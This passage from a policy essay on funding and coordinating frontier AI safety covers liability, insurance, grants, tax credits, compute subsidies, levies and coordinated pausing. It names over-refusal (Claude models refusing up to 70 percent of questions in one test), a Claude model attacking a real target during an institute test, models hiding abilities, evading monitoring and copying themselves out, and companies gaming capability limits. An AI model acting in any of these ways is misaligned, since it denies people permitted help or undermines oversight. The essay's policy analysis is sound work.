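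The largest developers may have more to lose. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth more than $1.25 trillion, so its shareholders could in theory bear the whole $1 trillion. The victims might still get little, because much of a company's value rests on expected future profits, and a disaster on that scale could wipe it out. But the owners would lose that value whether or not the victims were compensated, which gives them a reason for caution. The incentive weakens if the share price falls, if the harm is larger, or if nobody can prove who caused it. Liability might also be unenforceable after a catastrophe that killed most people, because the courts might not survive.

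A reactor accident could cause more harm than any company could pay for. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it, now about $16 billion. Victims can expect to be paid quickly up to that amount, but plant owners pay nothing for harm above it. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap if they obtain a safety certificate. To get the cap, developers might accept much stricter checks than they would volunteer for. But a $16 billion cap would reduce the developer's expected cost in the example above from $100 million to $16 million, so nearly all the safety would have to come from the certificate's requirements.

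The EU moved away from special liability rules for AI in early 2025, when the Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive. But a revised directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it deals better with a faulty medical chatbot than with a disaster that affects a whole economy.

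### When insurance reduces risk

A government could make developers insure against harm they could not pay for. In the example, the firm might have to buy cover for the $900 billion above its own worth. If the insurer charged only its expected payout, the premium would be $900 million a year. The firm already faced an expected loss of $100 million a year, so it would now bear the full $1 billion.

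Whether it would buy the $300 million safeguard depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

| Insurance | What the safeguard saves the firm each year | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | No |
| Covers harm above $100 billion; premium falls with the risk | $500 million | Yes |
| Covers harm above $100 billion; premium stays the same | $50 million | No |
| Covers all harm; premium stays the same | Nothing | No |

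The last row is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it. Insurers can make policyholders pay the first part of any loss, charge careful firms less, inspect firms, refuse to cover reckless ones, and reject claims from firms that broke the policy's terms. Some insurers have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, or have encouraged policyholders to meet requirements only on paper and hide information that might help someone sue them.

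Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds that insurance has the most room to improve safety where other incentives are weak. Firms already lose customers when their products fail often, so insurers add little incentive to prevent those failures. They can do more about rare disasters that mainly harm outsiders, which a firm may neglect because it couldn't pay the full damages, is overconfident or is focused on competing with its rivals. But rare disasters also provide little data for insurers to judge the risk. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the fair premiums based on their estimates differ tenfold.

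Competition among insurers can make this worse. A lenient insurer, unlike a lenient car inspector, eventually pays for its mistakes, but with a 1 in 1,000 risk it could collect premiums for decades before the first claim. If that claim were large enough, the insurer would go bankrupt too.

For these reasons, Trout doesn't expect the ordinary market to make frontier AI safer. He proposes a legal requirement to insure only against catastrophes, with a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then lose money if another caused a disaster, which would give them all a reason to pay for inspections and share safety methods. Similarly, after a serious accident at one US nuclear reactor, the owners of all the others must contribute to the compensation. Trout would also ban developers from relying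 on an insurer they own individually, since the risk would stay within the same company and no outsider would have a reason to check it.

### What insurers cover

Insurers have been more willing to cover everyday AI mistakes than disasters. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay if an AI system performs worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from faulty chatbots. These policies can modestly support safety, because an insurer will want to test a system before guaranteeing its performance.

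Some general insurers have tried to avoid AI risks altogether. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A business that loses its cover may use AI more carefully or demand more protection from its supplier. It may also continue uninsured, with less money to compensate anyone it harms.

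Frontier developers have found it hard to buy large policies. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though another source said the amount was much lower. $300 million is only 0.03 percent of the harm in the example. Private insurers could not come close to covering the rest, since natural disasters worldwide cost them only about $140 billion in 2024.

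A realistic requirement would therefore make the most difference to smaller developers. If a firm worth $2 billion had to carry $20 billion of cover, at a premium based on its risk, it would pay for ten times as much of the possible harm as it does now. The same policy would hardly change the incentives of a developer worth $1 trillion, though the insurer's inspectors might find something the developer had missed.

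## Can public money or taxes pay for safety work?

A law can make a developer test its own model, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to pay for a safety method that every rival can copy. In the example near the start, five companies each waited for another to pay 10 for a method worth 4 to each of them. If a government spent the 10 and published the result, the companies alone would gain 20.

Governments can also wait for each other to pay for safety research, since a method published in London works just as well in Tokyo. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that a powerful state may gain enough from a public good to pay for it whatever others do. A research programme that costs a country $100 million and saves it $300 million in expected damage from AI accidents is worth funding even if other countries benefit for free.

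A government can give researchers grants, test models itself, offer companies tax credits, reward successful inventions or provide cheap computing power. It can pay for any of these from general taxation or a levy on the AI industry. So far, most public money has gone to grants and government testing.

### What governments and donors spend

The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release and does its own safety research. In mid-2026 it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute but did not give the number of years it would cover.

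The institute also leads a fund for outside researchers called The Alignment Project, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. According to DIGIT, up to £5 million in cloud credits is also available to give researchers computing power. An earlier programme, described in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and other social systems from AI risks.

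The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year. The White House has asked Congress to raise this to $28 million in fiscal year 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). In June, a House committee approved a bill that would establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

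The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, had more than 125 staff in 2025. Its safety spending is hard to separate from that of the larger department it belongs to, but it includes a 2025 tender worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Private donors fund much of the independent research. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $25 million for tests of AI agents and planned a $40 million call for proposals in 2025 covering 21 areas of safety research. Much larger sums may follow. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, though it did not divide the sum between the two.

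The table compares some of these amounts with the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025. It converts pounds to dollars at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts the extra £120 million to $161 million.

| Funding | Amount | Time OpenAI took to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, one year | $89 million | 23 hours |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $40 million | 10 hours |
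| The Alignment Project, first round | $36 million | 9 hours |
| US center, one year | $10 million | Less than 3 hours |
| EU tender | About $10 million | Less than 3 hours |

Anthropic's safety spending is a fairer comparison than OpenAI's total spending, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's own estimate implies that it used about $580 million of computing power for safety research in the first half of 2026, roughly 13 times the UK institute's entire budget for six months. All these sums are tiny compared with the share of GDP that is optimal in Jones's model.

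A small institute can still be useful if it does what companies won't do for themselves. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit Britain's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and building testing tools that non-profits around the world have adopted. A company has little reason to give such tools to its rivals.

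### When the funder needs the companies

The UK institute cannot legally force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that it depends on developers' goodwill for early access. A developer that dislikes a report could delay access to its next model or offer it to a friendlier tester.

Some of the money comes from developers too. OpenAI gave The Alignment Project £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the first round's total. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* also lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business as backers. A new British laboratory for defending against biological threats will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies much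 less than their face value, and a laboratory that builds its work around these models would find it hard to switch suppliers.

While Anthropic was helping to fund its grants, the institute still reported in August 2026 that a Claude model had attacked a real target during one of the institute's tests. A single case can't show whether researchers soften less dramatic findings. Funding the institute entirely from taxes would remove one source of influence, but the institute would still need access to AI companies' models.

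Governments can also influence the institutes they fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared the center might alter or bury its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money. Unpublished tests may still help the government, but they are no longer a public good because other developers and researchers can't learn from them.

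### What a $10 million grant could advance

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts where a modest grant would do the most good. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only the areas they knew. The experts scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in damage. They also scored tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

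| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Better methods of evaluation | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14–15 |
| Control over who can access a model | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
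| Securing the software and hardware supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Stopping a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |

The experts thought $10 million could advance the first four areas but would achieve much less in the last three, which are mostly security engineering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes of two to five years for those three. The UK's extra £120 million would pay for sixteen grants of $10 million, so one government could fund every area in the top half of the table several times over.

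The exact ranking means little because the area with the highest combined score, forecasting what larger models will be able to do, had only three or four ratings. The scores for finding hidden abilities and for evaluation methods are more reliable because more people rated them. Nearly every respondent found at least one area both important and tractable, but many of them work in the areas they rated and might benefit from a grant.

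Finding hidden abilities in AI models is also a good use of public grants because the money is less likely to replace what companies would have spent themselves. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers may have a reason to understate what their models can do, such as avoiding stricter rules. A grant for making chatbots more accurate might pay for work that companies would fund anyway, since customers already reward it.

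Safety research can also lead to faster deployment. One respondent worried that forecasting what models will be able to do would help companies build more capable ones. When the UK government launched The Alignment Project, it promoted the research partly as a way to increase trust in AI and therefore adoption. Wider adoption is a benefit if models become safer at least as quickly as their use spreads. But in Gan's race model, companies responded to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancelled part of the gain.

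### A 30 percent tax credit

With a tax credit, companies choose the safety projects and the government pays part of the cost by lowering their taxes. With a 30 percent credit, a dollar of safety work costs the company 70 cents.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety and would spend $120 million with a tax credit. An ordinary credit applies to the full $120 million, while an incremental one applies only to the $20 million increase. The developer might also relabel $200 million of existing product work as safety research.

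| | Spending that earns the credit | Cost to the government | New safety work | Public cost per dollar of new safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary credit, honest reporting | $120 million | $36 million | $20 million | $1.80 |
| Ordinary credit, relabelling | $320 million | $96 million | $20 million | $4.80 |
| Incremental credit, honest reporting | $20 million | $6 million | $20 million | $0.30 |
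| Incremental credit, relabelling | $220 million | $66 million | $20 million | $3.30 |

With honest reporting, $30 million of the $36 million ordinary credit rewards work that the developer would have done anyway. The credit could still be worthwhile if each dollar of safety work prevents several dollars of harm to other people. An incremental credit is far cheaper, but relabelling increases its cost elevenfold. If the government compares each year's spending with the previous year's, a company that permanently raises its safety budget also gets the incremental credit only once.

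Companies relabel spending to get tax breaks. China once gave large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold. Chen, Liu and colleagues' *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) estimated that about 24 percent of the research these firms reported was really other expenses. Checking whether research counts as safety or capability work is even harder than checking whether spending counts as research.

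The United States already has a tax credit for research, but it does not favour safety research over capability research. A new credit for safety work would also need to pay cash to companies that owe no tax. OpenAI spent $21 billion more than it took in during 2025, so a credit that only reduced its tax bill would have given it little immediate reason to do more safety work.

### Why cheaper computing may not help

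Computing power is a large cost in AI research, so a government might try to encourage safety work by making it cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show why this can backfire. In their model, racing developers divide their computing power between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely:

p = B × X_p^β

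s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, s is safety, and X_p and X_s are the computing power used for each. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how strongly each kind of work responds to more computing power. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. A developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s / (1 + s).

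If cheaper computing leads a developer to double both X_p and X_s, its safety level s is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, s falls by 16 percent, and an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster drops to 77 percent. If θ is 0.5 instead, the chance rises to 83 percent. For identical developers, cheaper computing makes the race more dangerous whenever θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues established this by solving the model on a computer for many values, not by a formal proof.

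Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. It would be low if customers wanted only safe systems, as they mostly do with self-driving cars, and high if each new ability created dangers that existing safeguards could not handle.

The subsidies that Jensen and colleagues study apply to all of a developer's computing. Their formulas imply that a subsidy for safety computing alone can work much better. For example, a race between two identical developers with α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5 has a 19 percent chance of disaster. If the developers lose only the prize in a disaster, halving the price of all computing raises the risk to 21 percent, while halving the price of safety computing alone lowers it to 16 percent. With the safety subsidy, the developers use about 73 percent more computing for safety. They also use about 11 percent more for performance, because the prize is worth more when disaster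 is less likely, and this cancels some of the benefit.

The subsidy therefore depends on honest reporting. If developers could report all their performance work as safety work, they would again get all their computing at half price, and the risk would be 21 percent. Relabelling would then waste money and make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper computing if it commits to a certain level of safety. The government could then check the level of safety achieved instead of relying on how the developer classifies its work.

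A government might instead subsidise only the most careful developer. In the model, this reliably helps only if that developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developers differ in how much they fear a disaster, subsidising the less fearful one is often safer. The subsidy lets that developer take fewer risks, while the more fearful one won't neglect safety much to catch up.

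A very large subsidy to any one developer also makes the race safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. Smaller subsidies can make the race less safe. The result for large subsidies assumes that the winner's prize is fixed, but a real company earns more from a better model even without rivals.

Giving computing power to university researchers and public institutes avoids much of this problem because they aren't racing to sell a model. The UK plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. But researchers also need access to the leading models, which developers control, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidising that too. Researchers can also use public computers for capability research, so whoever runs them has to choose projects carefully.

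### Prizes and purchase commitments

A prize pays only for a result, so a company gains nothing by relabelling old work unless that work meets the target. For example, a government could train several models with hidden objectives and offer $50 million to the first team whose method finds all the objectives. If every team failed, the government would pay no prize money.

Teams competing for a prize would have to pay for their research in advance. A team with a 20 percent chance of winning $50 million can expect only $10 million on average, and a small laboratory may not be able to borrow against that. Prizes therefore suit well-funded companies better than university groups, unless the organiser also offers grants.

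In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises future purchases instead of a single payment. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand production. A government could similarly promise to buy monitoring software for its own departments if a product caught 95 percent of planted attacks with few false alarms.

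Both methods need a good test of success, and companies will design their products to pass it. For example, a technique that finds every objective the organisers planted in a model may miss one that the model developed by itself. Grants are better for problems that researchers don't yet know how to measure, including some of the most serious ones.

### A levy on computing or revenue

A levy would make the AI industry pay for shared safety work. According to Gan, Jones ends his study of safety spending by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should fund safety research. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, so a 1 percent levy on revenue would raise $680 million a year from that company alone, nearly eight times the UK institute's budget. Every developer would pay at the same rate, so none could gain an advantage by refusing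 to contribute.

A revenue levy is easier to collect because companies already report their sales, but a developer that builds a powerful model and uses it only internally would pay nothing on it. A levy on computing would cover that developer. It would also make computing more expensive. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, this makes the race safer if θ is above α/β and more dangerous if θ is below it. In either case, the money could pay for useful research. But if only one country charged the levy, developers might move some of their computing abroad.

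Jensen and colleagues also cite a model by Han and others in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk. The taxes, unlike the subsidies, could go too far and suppress useful innovation. A flat levy doesn't distinguish safe from unsafe development, so its effect on safety would depend mainly on how the government spent the money.

Earmarking the money would not guarantee that total spending rose. If a levy brought in $100 million for a public institute and the government cut its own $80 million grant, the institute would gain only $20 million. Compulsory payments would at least make the institute less dependent on any one company's generosity. But the US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half its budget from fees paid by the industries it regulates, and critics have long argued that the drug companies' share makes the agency too eager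 to approve their products quickly.

A levy set as a share of revenue would also raise less in a downturn, just when companies were most likely to cut their own safety work. A fixed yearly total, divided among developers by size, would protect the institute's budget but place a heavier burden on companies whose sales had fallen.

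## Can competing companies agree to slow down or share safety work?

Public money can pay for safety research, but it doesn't stop companies from building stronger models faster than researchers learn to control them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about that problem. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

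The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

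The modest request helps explain the support. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted only the option to pause, not a pause itself. A bolder letter in 2023 asked every company to stop its largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed it and no company paused. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, thought the new statement was far too soft. He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

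### What Anthropic will do alone

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

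On 30 November, Amodei announced several steps Anthropic was taking on its own and proposed others for legislation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

| Step | When Anthropic will take it |
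|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees | Now, alone |
| Delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027 | Now, alone |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones | Alone, as an experiment |
| Wait 60 to 90 days instead of 14 | Amodei proposes a law that binds every frontier developer |
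| Slow down or pause more generally | If other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do so too |

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

The steps Anthropic is taking alone would probably gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the longer wait that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months. These are middle estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty.

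The offer to pause has also become less clear. Anthropic's June offer included a temporary pause, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now argues for slowing down. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Three objections

Some opponents see the campaign as a way for the leading companies to protect their profits, and a joint slowdown could indeed save those companies a lot of money. If all the frontier developers had agreed to cut their research computing by a quarter in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have freed about $2.4 billion worth of computing, as much as it used to serve all its customers, without any other member of the agreement gaining on it. But companies outside the agreement would have caught up, and investors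 who had paid for rapid growth might have objected. The campaign's signatories also included people at companies that were not in the lead, such as Mistral AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026).

Others think supporters of the idea are naive about China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and policymakers fear a slowdown by the United States alone would let Chinese developers take the lead. The signatories asked for an international effort partly for this reason. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. He also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, a point Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s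 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The third objection is that companies are asking others to stop them when they could stop themselves. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Anthropic answers that a company that pauses alone only changes which company leads. That is a fair reason not to pause for a year, but it doesn't justify waiting for the federal government before taking smaller steps or starting talks with rivals. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have shown since August that they can delay some training and remain among the leaders.

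### Choosing what to limit

Companies that agree to slow down need a measure of progress that is hard to manipulate and means the same thing at each company. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed "common limits" that would use pretraining loss along with other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss is

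L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i

where n is the number of tokens in a test text and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity, another common measure, is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. That is close to the range of 0.68 to 0.7 in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

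The companies' figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as a single token, its loss per token is 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its loss per token is 0.69, although its prediction is no better. The companies could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

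A harder problem is that loss does not reflect the later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply to Pachocki and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of the article, gives some of the scores Kaplan used to compare OpenAI's older models.

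| Model | Pretraining loss | Score for general ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than the others | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's second concern is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He suggests also tracking a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

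*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could manipulate perplexity. The company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice this, but they might miss a subtler trick.

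Larsen and colleagues also worry that unused progress could build up during a limit. If researchers find methods that triple what a company can get from its chips, the company could advance suddenly when the limit ends or when it decides to cheat. Anyone who stole the methods could use them immediately. Even so, Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss, because it would slow progress for a while and the companies could improve the standard later. That seems right if the companies treat loss as one measure among several, since a limit on loss alone would mainly change how they train their models.

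### Checking that rivals comply

A company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have done the same, but its rivals don't want to show it their research. An outside evaluator can inspect each company's evidence and tell the others only whether that company has slowed down.

METR tried something similar with one company when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. METR could still say when it had relied on evidence it wasn't allowed to describe. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so even an evaluator with excellent access might be unsure whether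 a company had kept its word.

Anthropic has proposed that evaluators working inside the company also check how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Dean and Larsen expect an error of about 6 percent, so auditors could confirm the large cut in capability research described earlier, but not a cut from 66 to 62 percent of computing power. Companies can agree most easily on small first steps, but those are also the hardest to check.

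### When to pause and how to punish cheating

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers would regularly test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. The developers would then investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume once they met agreed safety conditions.

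The duty to pause together reduces what a company loses by testing honestly. Karnofsky felt pressure to judge Anthropic's models safe because a bad result could have stopped only his own company. If a bad result stops every company with a similar model, the company that reports it falls less far behind its competitors. It still loses sales, so it would be safer to have someone outside the company run the tests.

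The conditions for resuming work matter as much as the conditions for stopping it. Pachocki suggests that companies should not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. The first company to find such a method would have to share it, or it could keep its rivals at the limit for as long as it liked.

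The expected penalty for cheating also has to exceed the gain. Suppose the companies agree to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, and evaluators catch half of all violations. A company that skips the wait gains 60 days, so the penalty would have to be longer than 120 days to deter it. The companies could require a violator to wait that much longer before using its next model. But if it refused, the others might only be able to respond by resuming the race, which would also harm the public.

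### The antitrust obstacle

Companies could write penalties into a contract, but US courts generally won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal without considering any justification. A joint pause might fall into that group, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell new products.

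A court applying the rule of reason might still reject safety as a justification. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that the ban protected the public from dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI developers could argue that their risks are far larger and fall mainly on outsiders, but a company that lost would have to pay three times the damages. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court could deter companies even from an agreement that judges would eventually allow.

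He explains that the legal risk depends on how the companies organise a pause. Alaga and Schuett described four versions.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides to, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It has a contract with its rivals | High |
| Mutual auditor | It has its own contract with an auditor that its rivals also use | Between the two |
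| Legal requirement | The law orders it to | Mostly disappears |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties make an agreement between competitors more likely to work, but they also make the agreement easier to prove in court. The legally safest agreement for companies is therefore the one that does least to prevent a race.

Joint research and testing carry less antitrust risk because they don't usually reduce what each company can sell. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures, and companies that notify the government in advance face only single damages instead of triple. Two developers could probably build a test for biological risks together and decide separately what to do about the results. If they also agreed not to release any model that failed, the agreement would be closer to a joint limit on output.

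Technical cooperation can also hide collusion. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could similarly use a joint safety standard to agree on limits to their safety work.

Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to say when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. When he wrote in June 2026, the agencies had already opened a public inquiry into cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. Guidance from the agencies would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of danger would solve the problem more completely, because a company that obeys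 a legal order is not conspiring with its rivals. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, which already have a lot of market power.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised to set up four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

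The accord is voluntary. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it was described as "morally binding", and the signatories left open the possibility of turning the promises into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan points out that the accord has no penalties, no limit on speed and no duty to publish the audits. In Gan's model, it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from moving faster.

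The outside auditors could still help if the companies ever agreed on a limit, because they would already know the companies' systems and could start checking sooner. But each company chooses its own auditor, and evidence from car inspections and factory audits suggests that some will prefer a lenient one. The regular meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, as Gan noted in November, even though the promises concern safety controls and not output.

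### Shared safety work

Companies have found it much easier to share safety work than to slow down. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its founders and several charities committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025, the members agreed to share information about threats, worrying new abilities and weaknesses in their models.

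The forum also publishes shared methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a test in which beginners attempt simulated versions of the main steps in a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. The difference in success between the two groups shows how much the model helps. If developers use the same method, outsiders can compare their results, and a company can't easily make its model look safer by choosing an easier test.

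In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in one factual accuracy test, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes. Each company had a reason to look for faults the other might prefer to overlook. Neither had to delay a product, which made the exercise easy to agree to but limited what it could achieve.

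### Companies outside the agreement

An agreement among a few leading companies lasts only as long as they can tolerate others catching up. Suppose its members are six months ahead of the nearest outsider and halve their speed, while the outsider continues at full speed. The outsider would catch up in 12 months. If half of its progress came from copying the leaders, their slowdown would also cut its speed by a quarter, and catching up would take 24 months.

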